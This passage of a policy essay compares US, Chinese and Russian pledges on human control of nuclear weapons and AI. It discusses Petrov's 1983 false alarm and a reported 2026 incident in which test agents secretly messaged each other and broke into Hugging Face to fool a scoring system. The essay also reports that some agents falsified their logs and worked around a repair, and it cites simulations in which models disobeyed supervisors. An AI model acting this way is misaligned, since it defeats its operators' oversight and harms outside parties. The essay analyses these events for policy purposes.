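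Two provisions in the directive deal with a system that has started to go wrong. A weapon must break off an attack, or ask the operator before continuing, if it can't complete the attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. The "Governable" principle, one of the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles that the directive reprints, requires the department to build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior."

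The United States included a similar deactivation clause in the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI, in February 2023. The November version dropped the nuclear sentence and softened the deactivation clause. Under the new clause, states should have "appropriate safeguards", with deactivation as one example.

None of the pledges that the nuclear powers adopted between 2022 and mid-2026 requires a state to detect unintended behavior in AI near its nuclear forces or to switch off a system that shows it. China's 2025 pledge, which mentions "unauthorized actions," gives a purpose for human control but does not require any action once control has failed.

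This gap would matter if a nuclear force ever used a general-purpose model for staff work. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which language models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. No state has given a model such access, but the pledges impose no duty on a state whose model goes beyond what its supervisors allowed.

### Five missiles in September 1983

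Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from satellites watching American missile fields. The warning system signaled one missile launch, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were dangerously bad.

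Petrov's job was to assess what the system showed and report it to his superiors, who would inform the general staff and, through them, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. He could not launch anything himself. He later told David Hoffman and other journalists that his instructions were to report a warning with that rating as real. Instead, he told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he wasn't sure and later put the odds at about even.

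He had several reasons for doubt. He had been trained to expect an enormous American first strike, and five missiles would achieve little except retaliation. The satellite system was new, and he didn't trust it. Ground radars, which should have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing.

Analysts later traced the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The satellites viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against black space, but that night the sun, the clouds and one satellite lined up so that the reflection looked like a launch. No part had broken, so the false alarm was not a malfunction. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for leaving the duty log blank, though he explained that he had been holding a telephone in one hand and the intercom in the other.

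Nobody knows how close this came to war. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no decision on nuclear use could rest on a single source of data, and that one man could not have started or prevented a nuclear war. Russia had an interest in saying so, but several people did stand between Petrov's report and a launch, and any of them might have waited for radar confirmation.

The Petrov story shows the importance of human judgment in what a leader is told, though it is often cited as proof that humans must decide on nuclear use. Andropov never had to decide anything that night, and if Petrov had reported a real attack, a human would still have made the decision. Either report would have been consistent with the Lima sentence, which doesn't cover the information that reaches the leader.

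Nor was it enough that he was human. An officer who simply relayed the computer's rating would have added nothing. Petrov helped because he knew something that the satellites could not detect, namely what an American attack would probably look like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack that night was 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a satellite false alarm was 1 in 1,000. An alarm would then mean a real attack about 9 percent of the time. Suppose also that only 1 real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms nearly always show a handful. The chance of a real attack falls to

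(0.0001 × 0.01) / (0.0001 × 0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1 percent. The computer's rating described the quality of the signal and took no account of American strategy.

Engineers could have programmed part of Petrov's judgment into the system. A rule that no satellite warning counts as an attack until radar confirms it would have caught the error without him, though in a real attack the leadership would have had several minutes less to respond. His reasoning that a real attack would involve many more missiles makes a worse rule, because an officer following it would have dismissed a few missiles fired to kill the Soviet leaders. It was also partly luck that Petrov was on duty. He was an engineer who took occasional shifts as duty officer, and he believed that colleagues with purely military training would have passed the warning on.

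### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in environments cut off from the internet and from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

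To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve hidden data from a program by exploiting one specified flaw. The test's developers estimate that they unintentionally made this impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the programs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

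The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without exploiting the flaw. But some had read the published paper about the test and concluded that the scoring software would reject data obtained that way. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face more to learn how the scoring worked and fool it than to find answers. Fortune (2026) had earlier described them as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI still considers this a primary motive. The two accounts are compatible. When METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 participants, 97 showed interest in the scoring and 89 in solutions, though METR's researchers had no time to check the classification closely. OpenAI's version of the scoring software did not check how an agent got the data, so the agents gained nothing from trying to fool it.

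This is the clearest public case of systems competently pursuing an aim nobody gave them. OpenAI's staff wanted to measure a skill, but the agents pursued a passing score. OpenAI's technical report calls their actions "unintended," which is true of the operators, who had told each agent to use only the specified flaw. It is less clearly true of the designers, because OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the model, and that the training had rewarded them. The aim therefore came from OpenAI's training, although nobody at OpenAI chose it.

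The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the attack. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Another agent paused because it had no authority to proceed, then continued when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

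A nuclear launch crew would have checked such an order against codes that tie it to the President. Some of the agents started signing their messages cryptographically, and METR counted 429 signed messages. But none of the agents was entitled to give orders, and a signature showed only that a message came from the same agent as an earlier one.

The break-in resembles an unintended engagement because the agents attacked software, roughly as OpenAI had told them to, but against a target nobody had assigned. The Pentagon's directive would not cover it, since the agents were not weapons and their abilities were in cyberspace.

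OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led responders to a run of the same test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the agents' activity had crashed a shared internal service, OpenAI took the service offline and repaired it. Testing resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had found another way around the restrictions. They broke into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. It did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20, after a new alert about its own systems.

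Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, this was not loss of control, because OpenAI had a clear way to stop the agents once it knew what they were doing. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" that such incidents are now possible. The account of the agents' aims is less certain than the dates. METR's researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts and only six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them.

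### Trying the deactivation clause on both cases

The Pentagon's deactivation clause works only if somebody notices the unintended behavior, people can switch the system off, and the system does not work around the switch.

In 1983 Petrov noticed the false alarm within minutes, and a satellite does not work around attempts to stop it. But switching the system off would have been a poor remedy, because it would have left the Soviet Union without its earliest source of warning during a tense period, when a real attack might have followed the false alarm. The danger was that people might believe the report, and the remedy was for someone to disregard it. The clause's wording is "disengage or deactivate," and "disengage" can be stretched to cover setting aside one sensor's report while the sensor keeps running. For nuclear warning, disengaging in this sense is more useful than deactivating.

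The clause fits the Hugging Face incident better but would not have prevented it, because it applies to "deployed" systems and these agents were being tested. Even if it had applied, staff would have had to recognize the problem. Several people at OpenAI saw part of it, but the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not grasp that agents were communicating with each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved some of its monitoring with hindsight from this incident.

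Armed forces may be no better at noticing unintended behavior. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the office that teaches the department's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its 10 positions by February 2026.

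OpenAI could switch its agents off, but it did not end the attack this way. METR found that many agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on July 12. It doesn't know why, but suspects that some unrelated process ended them. Hugging Face dealt with the remaining agents. By July 23 OpenAI had reported that the family of research models was shut down, but it found and stopped one more version on July 29. Switching off a system also may not remove what it has made. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left in a shared store to regain high-level access to OpenAI's systems.

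METR did not report any agent resisting shutdown. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, some of the remaining agents waited, and one told the others that its credential no longer worked. The agents did work around the July 5 repair. OpenAI had not designed that repair as an off switch, but it served the same purpose of stopping unwanted behavior. It held for about three days.

A misaligned system most directly breaks the assumption that it won't work around the switch. It can also make its behavior harder to notice by behaving well when it recognizes a test or by altering its own records. About 7 percent of the agents in METR's data falsified part of the log of their actions. The trials were small, and the stated reasons concerned the scoring software rather than human reviewers, but a false log would also mislead a human.

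Whether people can still switch off a misaligned system depends mostly on where it runs. OpenAI's agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, but the company could not have switched off copies running on machines it couldn't find.

In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Since the incident, OpenAI has changed its policy, and responders to the most severe alerts are now supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down such activity without waiting for anyone. Removing humans from the decision to stop seems reasonable for an AI agent, since a mistaken shutdown would lose an experiment or delay a task. A nuclear state could not safely adopt the same rule for its warning system, because an enemy who learned how to trigger the shutdown could disable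 the system just before an attack.

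## Whether the United States, China and Russia mean the same thing

Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, OpenAI did not lose control of its agents in July 2026, but under a looser definition it did. The nuclear pledges have a similar weakness. If governments understand "human control" differently, they may disagree about whether an incident violated a pledge.

### A test for a shared notion

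Two governments may agree that humans must keep control and still disagree about whether they did in a particular case. One could test whether they mean the same thing by describing cases to both in detail, without naming the countries where they happened, and asking whether humans kept control. If both give the same answers, they mean the same thing, even if they use different words for it.

The country has to stay unnamed because a government accused of losing control will usually deny it. The answers don't have to match every time, since people can share a concept, such as baldness, and still disagree about borderline cases. But they should match in the cases that a crisis is likely to produce. The Straits Times reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University fears Washington and Beijing could use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy.

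No government has taken such a test, so outsiders have to infer the answers from what each one has published.

### Machine, officer or political authority

A promise of human control may mean that a machine must not act without a person, that an officer must not act without orders, or that leaders have the final say.

The American texts are mainly about the role of machines. Congress protected "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions, meaning that a person must act before a weapon launches. The 2026 report to the NPT Review Conference also calls for a human in the loop for informing the President. Both texts assume the President's authority and protect human involvement in the steps before and after the decision.

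China's 2025 white paper says that humans take "the ultimate responsibility" and that human control should prevent "unauthorized actions." Responsibility determines who is accountable for the outcome. It is weaker than control, because a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite she had no chance to prevent. "Unauthorized actions" could refer to an officer's actions as well as a machine's.

Russia's 2026 report is mostly about political authority. In it, Russia promises a decisive role for human involvement and judgment, but the only people the report mentions are the highest military and political leaders, who exercise strict oversight.

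The table applies these texts to four hypothetical cases. The answers are inferences from the wording, and a government might answer differently.

| Case | American texts | China's 2025 white paper | Russia's 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning software decides on a launch, and missiles fly without any leader's order | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| A colonel launches on his own judgment | Not covered | Lost, if "unauthorized actions" include people's | Lost |
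| The leader orders a launch, and software carries out every later step | Lost | Probably kept | Probably kept |
| Software alone decides which warnings reach the leader, who then orders a launch | Lost, if no human took part in informing the leader | Unclear | Probably kept |

All three governments would give the same answer in the first case, which Biden and Xi addressed in Lima, so they seem to share a narrow notion of human control.

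The gap in the colonel's case is less serious than it looks. The American wording on AI doesn't cover him because there was no presidential decision to inform or execute, but other American rules forbid what he did. Each government probably wrote about the danger that worried it most and would accept the others' answers on this case.

The difference is harder to dismiss when the launch order is automated. A Chinese or Russian official could reasonably say that the leader made the decision and the equipment carried it out, while American law treats the absence of a launch crew as a loss of human control in itself.

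### What Russia told the United Nations

Russia's fullest account of control is its reply to a General Assembly resolution on military AI. The reply covers military AI in general and does not single out nuclear weapons. Russia probably wrote it in the first half of 2025, since the United Nations report summarizing the replies, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), came out that June. That October, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) referred other states to the reply as a detailed statement of its position. The Arms Control Association dates the reply to December 2024, which is the date of the resolution.

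In the reply, Russia calls human control "an important constraint" on AI-enabled weapons. It wants a human operator "or the upper-level control system" to be able to intervene and, if necessary, switch a weapon off. Under that wording, one machine could supervise another. Russia also insists that each state may choose its own methods, including methods "other than direct control." It lists eight, including greater reliability, realistic testing, timely deactivation, trained operators, supervision of manufacturing, and limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration. Russia gave the same list in an earlier comment on autonomous weapons, so this seems to be settled policy.

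By this account, a commander can control a drone that nobody watches in flight if he has limited where it goes and what it may hit. This isn't absurd, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control doesn't require anyone to approve each action either. But this kind of control is very different from an American launch crew's "positive human actions."

Russia also recommends that armed forces reduce risk by giving priority to using AI to gather and process information for military decisions. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France singled out this stage as one where humans must stay involved. The two positions are compatible, because a human can supervise the processing and Russia wants operators to monitor these systems continuously. But Russia presents using AI at this stage as a safer choice, while the three Western governments treat it as a reason for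 caution.

The three countries may also disagree about why a human should make the decision. Russia says one advantage of AI weapons is that they avoid errors caused by an operator's mental state or "moral, religious, ethical attitudes." Lin wanted humans to decide on nuclear use partly because they can show compassion and mercy. But the Russian passage is about hitting the right target on a battlefield, and Russia might not say the same about a nuclear launch.

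Russia's reply is best known for rejecting "meaningful human control" and similar phrases about human involvement and judgment. It also rejects four terms that other states apply to AI systems: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The Arms Control Association attributes the rejection to the lack of clear legal definitions, but Russia argues, in the unofficial translation, that such terms "have no general relation to law" and only politicize the debate. This objection is stronger because states can supply a missing definition, but defining a term that has nothing to do with law would not make it belong in a legal discussion.

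Russia's reply offers some support for reading this as a sign that Russia takes definitions seriously, rather than as evidence that there is no shared notion. Russia complains that international law has no agreed definition of AI-enabled weapons, says that this complicates the debate, and calls several times for common terminology. It also sets requirements for a definition, such as that scientists, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists should all understand it in the same way.

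The definition Russia describes is of weapons, not of human control. It would have to allow for future technology, avoid limiting technological progress and rest on more than the weapons' functions, so it is hard to see what would qualify. Russia calls talks on rules for "responsible" use premature and wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. About a year later, its own nuclear pledge relied on "involvement" and "judgment," two words from the phrases it had rejected.

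Russia also rejects the term "reliability," yet it lists "increased reliability" first among its methods of control. The most likely explanation is that Russia accepts reliability as a goal for its engineers but not as a standard by which other states could judge them. It also resents where the terms come from. In its reply, Russia calls the Western-organized summits on responsible military AI "destructive," and it was not invited to the one in Seoul.

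Russia describes its notion of control in more detail than any nuclear pledge does. But as with Mexico's resolution, it objects to other states having a say in what counts as control.

### Two glossaries for one list of words

The United States and China, at least, have had help defining their terms. Since October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security. It is a "track-two" dialogue, in which private experts can suggest ideas without committing their governments. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* mentions funding from two foundations and meetings in neutral countries. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds.

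The Chinese side has good official contacts. Its working group on terms includes two retired senior colonels and two professors from the National University of Defense Technology, and CISS does research commissioned by the Foreign Ministry.

The American and Chinese participants noticed early on that they lacked shared definitions, which limited how precisely they could understand each other, as Brookings (2025) recalled at an event that January. They agreed on a list of terms, and each team wrote its own definitions. The American definitions are in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and the Chinese ones are in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the teams proposed 20 more terms in Munich in February 2025, and each defined nine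 of them. The term "loss of control" followed around the end of that year.

The two sides therefore agreed on which terms to discuss but did not jointly define any of them. The American experts add that their definitions are not official.

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether they are lawful, and have training on a tested weapon | Humans confirm critical steps, such as verifying a target and launching a strike |
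| Controllability | People can understand, regulate and manage how a system decides and what it produces | Human judgment enters every stage from research to use, people can direct, suspend or end the system's behavior, and a human is finally responsible |
| Reliability | The system has well-defined uses, and its makers test it within them throughout its life | The system consistently pursues its intended goals under various conditions, resists attack and has a fallback |
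| Loss of control | Humans are unable to direct or oversee the system | The system doesn't follow human-intended objectives, or humans can't effectively oversee it and intervene |
| Unintended behavior | No separate entry, but part of the definition of "governability" | The closest match is "behavioral loss of control" |

Under the American definition of meaningful human control, the president who approves every recommendation without the means to question it clearly lacks control, because she doesn't have the information for an informed decision. The Chinese answer is less certain. She does confirm the critical step, but the Chinese experts also say that humans should not rely "exclusively" on what sensors and weapons predict, and a strict reader could conclude that she does. Both definitions were written for conventional weapons.

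The Chinese team notes that "meaningful human control" is a phrase scholars use, not an official military term. In the Chinese edition, Tsinghua CISS translates it as *you mudi de renlei kongzhi* (有目的的人类控制), literally "purposeful human control." This translation loses some of what campaigners wanted from "meaningful," because an operator who presses a button without understanding what it does may still have a purpose.

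The Chinese term with official backing is *kekongxing* (可控性), "controllability," which the glossary also calls "human control" (*renlei kongzhi*, 人类控制). The entry's footnotes cite the Foreign Ministry's position papers on military AI (December 2021) and AI ethics (November 2022). The entry ends by assigning final responsibility to a human, much as the 2025 white paper does. This suggests that Beijing sees responsibility as part of control, not a substitute for it, which makes the white paper's wording stronger than it looks in English.

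A system nobody could stop would be uncontrollable under both definitions of controllability, but the definitions differ on frontier models. The American experts' definition includes the ability to understand a system's decision-making, which engineers largely lack for these models, so on a strict reading no frontier model is controllable. Under the Chinese definition, a frontier model could be controllable if people can direct, supervise and suspend it.

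The American experts' definition of reliability, borrowed from the Pentagon's principle, covers what developers should do, while the Chinese experts' definition describes a property of the system. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test might meet the American definition, because its developers tested it. It would be unreliable under the Chinese definition, though possibly nobody would notice. Neither team mentions probabilities, which nuclear engineers would consider essential.

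### How far China's notion reaches

The Chinese glossary also reproduces a working paper that China submitted to UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2022. China wanted to ban "unacceptable" weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once activated, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what humans predicted. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would not cover an automatic nuclear retaliation system that follows fixed rules, because it doesn't learn. China probably didn't have such a system in mind, and its pledge in Lima rules it out anyway. But the example shows that a ban on the worst weapons covers much less than a general demand for human control. Russia might reject even this ban, because it opposed sorting AI weapons into "bad" and "good" in its UN reply.

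Chinese experts don't seem to think guarding the final decision is enough. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that the hard problem goes beyond "controlling the button," because armed forces embed AI at many points in complex systems of people and machines. Sun Chenghao of CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. He suggests the two countries break nuclear systems down into steps and look for the risks in each, which is close to the thinking behind the 2022 Western formula.

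A Chinese defense ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, went further in March 2026 when a reporter asked about American military operations in Venezuela and Iran. He criticized letting AI influence decisions about war too much, according to a transcript in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("Military Uses of AI Should Be Led by Humans and Kept from Running Out of Control"). His criticism covers what informs a decision, which the Lima sentence leaves out. But he was talking about American conduct, and Beijing has not promised to limit AI's influence on its own decisions. Similarly, Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a study of how American military AI affects strategic stability, accuse Washington of letting AI spread from conventional into nuclear weapons. A government is likely to set a stricter standard for its rival than for itself, so the test has to leave out the country's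 name.

### Losing control in Chinese and in English

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese literature had no established definition of *shikong* (失控), "loss of control," for AI. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the glossary's Chinese entry on the term. The problem extends beyond China. Mueller and Snell (2026) complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length often don't first establish what control is.

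Under Li's definition, control is lost if either the system doesn't operate in line with human-intended objectives or humans can't effectively oversee it and intervene. The break-in at Hugging Face therefore counts as loss of control, because the agents pursued an aim that nobody had given them. Whether it meets the American experts' definition is arguable. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but for more than a week after the break-in it didn't know they were responsible, so it could hardly have been overseeing them effectively.

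The first part of Li's definition is probably too broad, because taken literally it would count everyday malfunctions as loss of control. If AI software in a radar keeps mistaking geese for bombers, it isn't doing what people intended, so under this definition they have lost control of it, even if a technician can switch it off immediately.

Li also quotes China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of 2025, which uses the language of control for two different dangers. One is an AI system that gains unexpected abilities, acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The framework describes this as AI breaking away from human control (*tuoli renlei kongzhi*, 脱离人类控制). Apart from the self-awareness, this resembles the scenario that worries the International AI Safety Report's panel. The other danger, which the framework calls *shikong* ("loss of control"),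 is that terrorists might use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. English-speaking experts would normally call that misuse. A Chinese official and an American official could therefore discuss "loss of control" without realizing at first that one of them meant terrorists' use of AI.

Li then borrows two standards from international law that courts use to decide whether a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group abroad. Under "effective control," the state must have given direct orders for the act in question. Under "overall control," the state need only have helped organize or plan the group's military actions, in addition to financing, training or equipping it. Li suggests applying these standards to an AI system in place of the armed group.

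The nuclear pledges clearly require something like effective control, meaning a specific order for a specific launch. OpenAI had overall control of its agents, since it trained, equipped and organized them, but it did not have effective control of the attack, which nobody had ordered. This distinction could be useful because it explains why a developer may be held responsible for something it didn't want. But judges designed these standards to decide whose act something was, not whether anybody could have stopped it. A government that has trained and directed a militia for years, for example, may find that the militia no longer obeys.

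### Control and the security of party rule

Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that China sees AI's risks as a question of both international security and "regime and party security," meaning the Communist Party's hold on power.

The party's concern is clearest in the rules for chatbots. Since 2023 China has required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbidden content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Suppose a chatbot gives a student in Shanghai an accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Most American experts would see no loss of control, because the chatbot did what its user asked and its developer can still switch it off. A Chinese regulator might well see one, because the chatbot said something the authorities forbid. The US government has also acted on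 political preferences about AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid buying "woke" models, but that order did not govern what a company's chatbot could tell the public.

When the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2025) asks that AI remain "secure, reliable, and controllable," the word "controllable" may cover more than an American reader expects, including control by the party. Concern about party control probably also shapes the white paper's phrase about unauthorized actions. The Chinese armed forces serve the party, whose leader chairs the commission that commands them, so a weapon that acted without permission would be a failure of the party's command as well as a military accident. This is an inference, since the white paper does not mention the party in that sentence.

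The Chinese Communist Party's concern for its own security could make cooperation with Washington easier or harder. A frontier model that escaped its developer and spread across Chinese networks would threaten the party's control of information, so Beijing has its own reasons to prevent this. But the party also has a reason to keep foreigners away from the systems it uses to govern, and it may suspect that American talk of AI safety is a way to gain access to them.

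Chinese officials already use *renlei kongzhi* ("human control") for AI systems in general, so they need no new term to extend the idea from nuclear weapons to all AI. After Xi met Trump in September 2026, the Chinese government said that "AI must be kept under human control," according to the account Lonergan quotes. The passages she quotes from the American account mention risks, benefits and incidents, but not control.

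## The argument for carrying nuclear commitments over to general-purpose AI

China's September 2026 position that "AI must be kept under human control" applies to chatbots as well as missiles. If this principle follows from the nuclear pledges, the nuclear powers have already accepted much of what they would need to accept about AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Otherwise, the pledges are at most a precedent, and anyone who wants states to keep general-purpose AI under control will have to argue for it separately.

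### What Trump and Xi said in 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Further statements followed in the autumn, but they vary in who made them and how official they are.

On September 24, Xi said at the White House that the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control" (Hindustan Times, *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*). He returned to the point in the Oval Office, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which Stan (2026) quotes in *‘Always under human control’*. In that account, Trump said only that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more on it. A few hours earlier, he had posted online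 that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is." The call for human control is therefore China's position, not a joint one.

The United States and China agreed to something more modest. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of super intelligence (SI), the administration's name for AI, and a communication channel for SI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the Chinese version beside the American one. The two are almost identical, but China's uses "AI," although the White House had said that both sides agreed to use the new term, according to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*. Neither government mentioned human control in these passages, and Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out that the White House did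 not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, added that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance."

On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to the Chinese position. He said in New York that he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing new models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was speaking of AI in general, not only weapons. But he was describing a topic for discussion, and sharing methods would not commit either government to using them.

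Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans "involved in any military decisions that SI makes." He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous" in major military actions. The Straits Times reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The American broadcaster VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference.

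China's published account is more general. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, 2026). Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An Algorithm Must Not Decide on Life and Death") says the foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems. Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately. China had declared in its 2025 white paper that all its relevant weapons systems are under human control, so Xi would have given up little by agreeing. But the only public evidence for the military agreement is one American official's account of a private meeting.

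The leaders seem to have treated nuclear weapons and AI as separate subjects. In News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), Bessent mentions a discussion of containing the growth of nuclear weapons alongside the AI agreement. In a joint declaration in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. The summary in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* includes nothing about AI. No new AI commitment seems to have followed by December 3, when The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described military talks on unsafe encounters ahead of a fourth Trump–Xi meeting.

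Bessent's wording is loose. In one interview he referred to "any military decisions," "major military actions" and the launch of a "major military operation." A drone that picks its own target makes a military decision but doesn't conduct a major operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments still have to decide what counts as major and how much human participation is enough. On a narrow reading the agreement rules out very little, since nobody could stage an invasion without humans. Automatic nuclear retaliation is one of the few major operations that software could launch alone, and Biden and Xi had already ruled that out in Lima. A large cyberattack by AI agents is another, and the November wording would add a restriction there.

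### The argument step by step

Lonergan writes that China's September sentence "echoes" the Lima pledge. Someone who thinks the resemblance goes deeper could argue as follows:

1. A government that makes a human-control pledge accepts that some decisions must stay with humans, however capable AI becomes.
2. Its reason is that machines make mistakes and can't answer for them.
3. This reason applies just as well to general-purpose AI, including systems that act outside their instructions.
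4. A government that accepts a reason in one case can be held to it in similar cases.

C: So the governments that made the pledges are committed to keeping general-purpose AI under human control.

If this argument works, diplomats can start from something the United States and China have already said together. But it requires more than a common interest. In June 2026, China Daily quoted an expert named Teng, who noted that Washington and Moscow cooperated on nuclear risks while competing fiercely, and said the same logic applies to AI. He suggested limiting cooperation to areas of shared risk, such as AI-enabled cybercrime, crisis communication and the safety testing of models. His argument requires only a danger that both countries want to avoid. The argument from the nuclear commitment is about consistency, so it fails if the nuclear and AI cases differ in a way that bears on the reason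 for that commitment.

### Error, accountability and authority

The pledges fit the first premise fairly well. None of them expires when AI reaches some level of skill, and Russia described its approach as constant despite "technological progress." But the first premise is hard to reconcile with the second premise's point about mistakes. If humans must decide because machines make mistakes, that reason weakens as machines improve. A government that cared only about mistakes would promise to keep humans in charge only until software made fewer of them than people do. A commitment meant to hold "however capable AI becomes" therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on capability.

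Accountability is one such reason. Voters can remove a president and a court can try a general, but punishing software would achieve nothing. Still, accountability doesn't require a human to make each decision. Elevators have run without operators for decades, and when one falls, the manufacturer or the building's owner has to answer for it.

The governments point mostly to another reason, authority. Phrases in their texts such as "sovereign decisions" and "unauthorized actions" concern who is entitled to order the use of weapons. If that is the reason, a perfectly reliable machine is as unacceptable as a faulty one, just as a colonel with excellent judgment may not launch on his own. Governments also had rivals in mind. When Biden and Xi spoke in Lima, each had an interest in the other not fearing an accidental launch.

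How much a government's pledge covers depends on why the government made it. The table applies four possible reasons to two borderline cases.

| Possible reason for the pledge | An AI agent gets into a nuclear network unasked | A company lets AI build its successor |
|---|---|---|
| Machines make mistakes | Applies | Applies until AI makes fewer mistakes than the researchers do |
| Nobody can hold a machine to account | Applies weakly, since its developer can answer for it | Applies if nobody at the company understands the result |
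| Only lawful leaders may decide on nuclear war | Applies if the agent affects what leaders see or can do | Doesn't apply, unless the successor could threaten the state |
| Rivals should not fear an accidental launch | Applies | Hardly applies |

If governments pledged human control of nuclear weapons mainly to protect their own authority, the argument applies to far fewer cases of losing control of AI. An unstoppable system spreading through a country's networks would threaten the government's authority, and a government that guards its authority closely has a strong motive to prevent that. The pledge would then carry over to the worst cases, but not to an agent that wipes a company's customer records.

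### Handing over and taking
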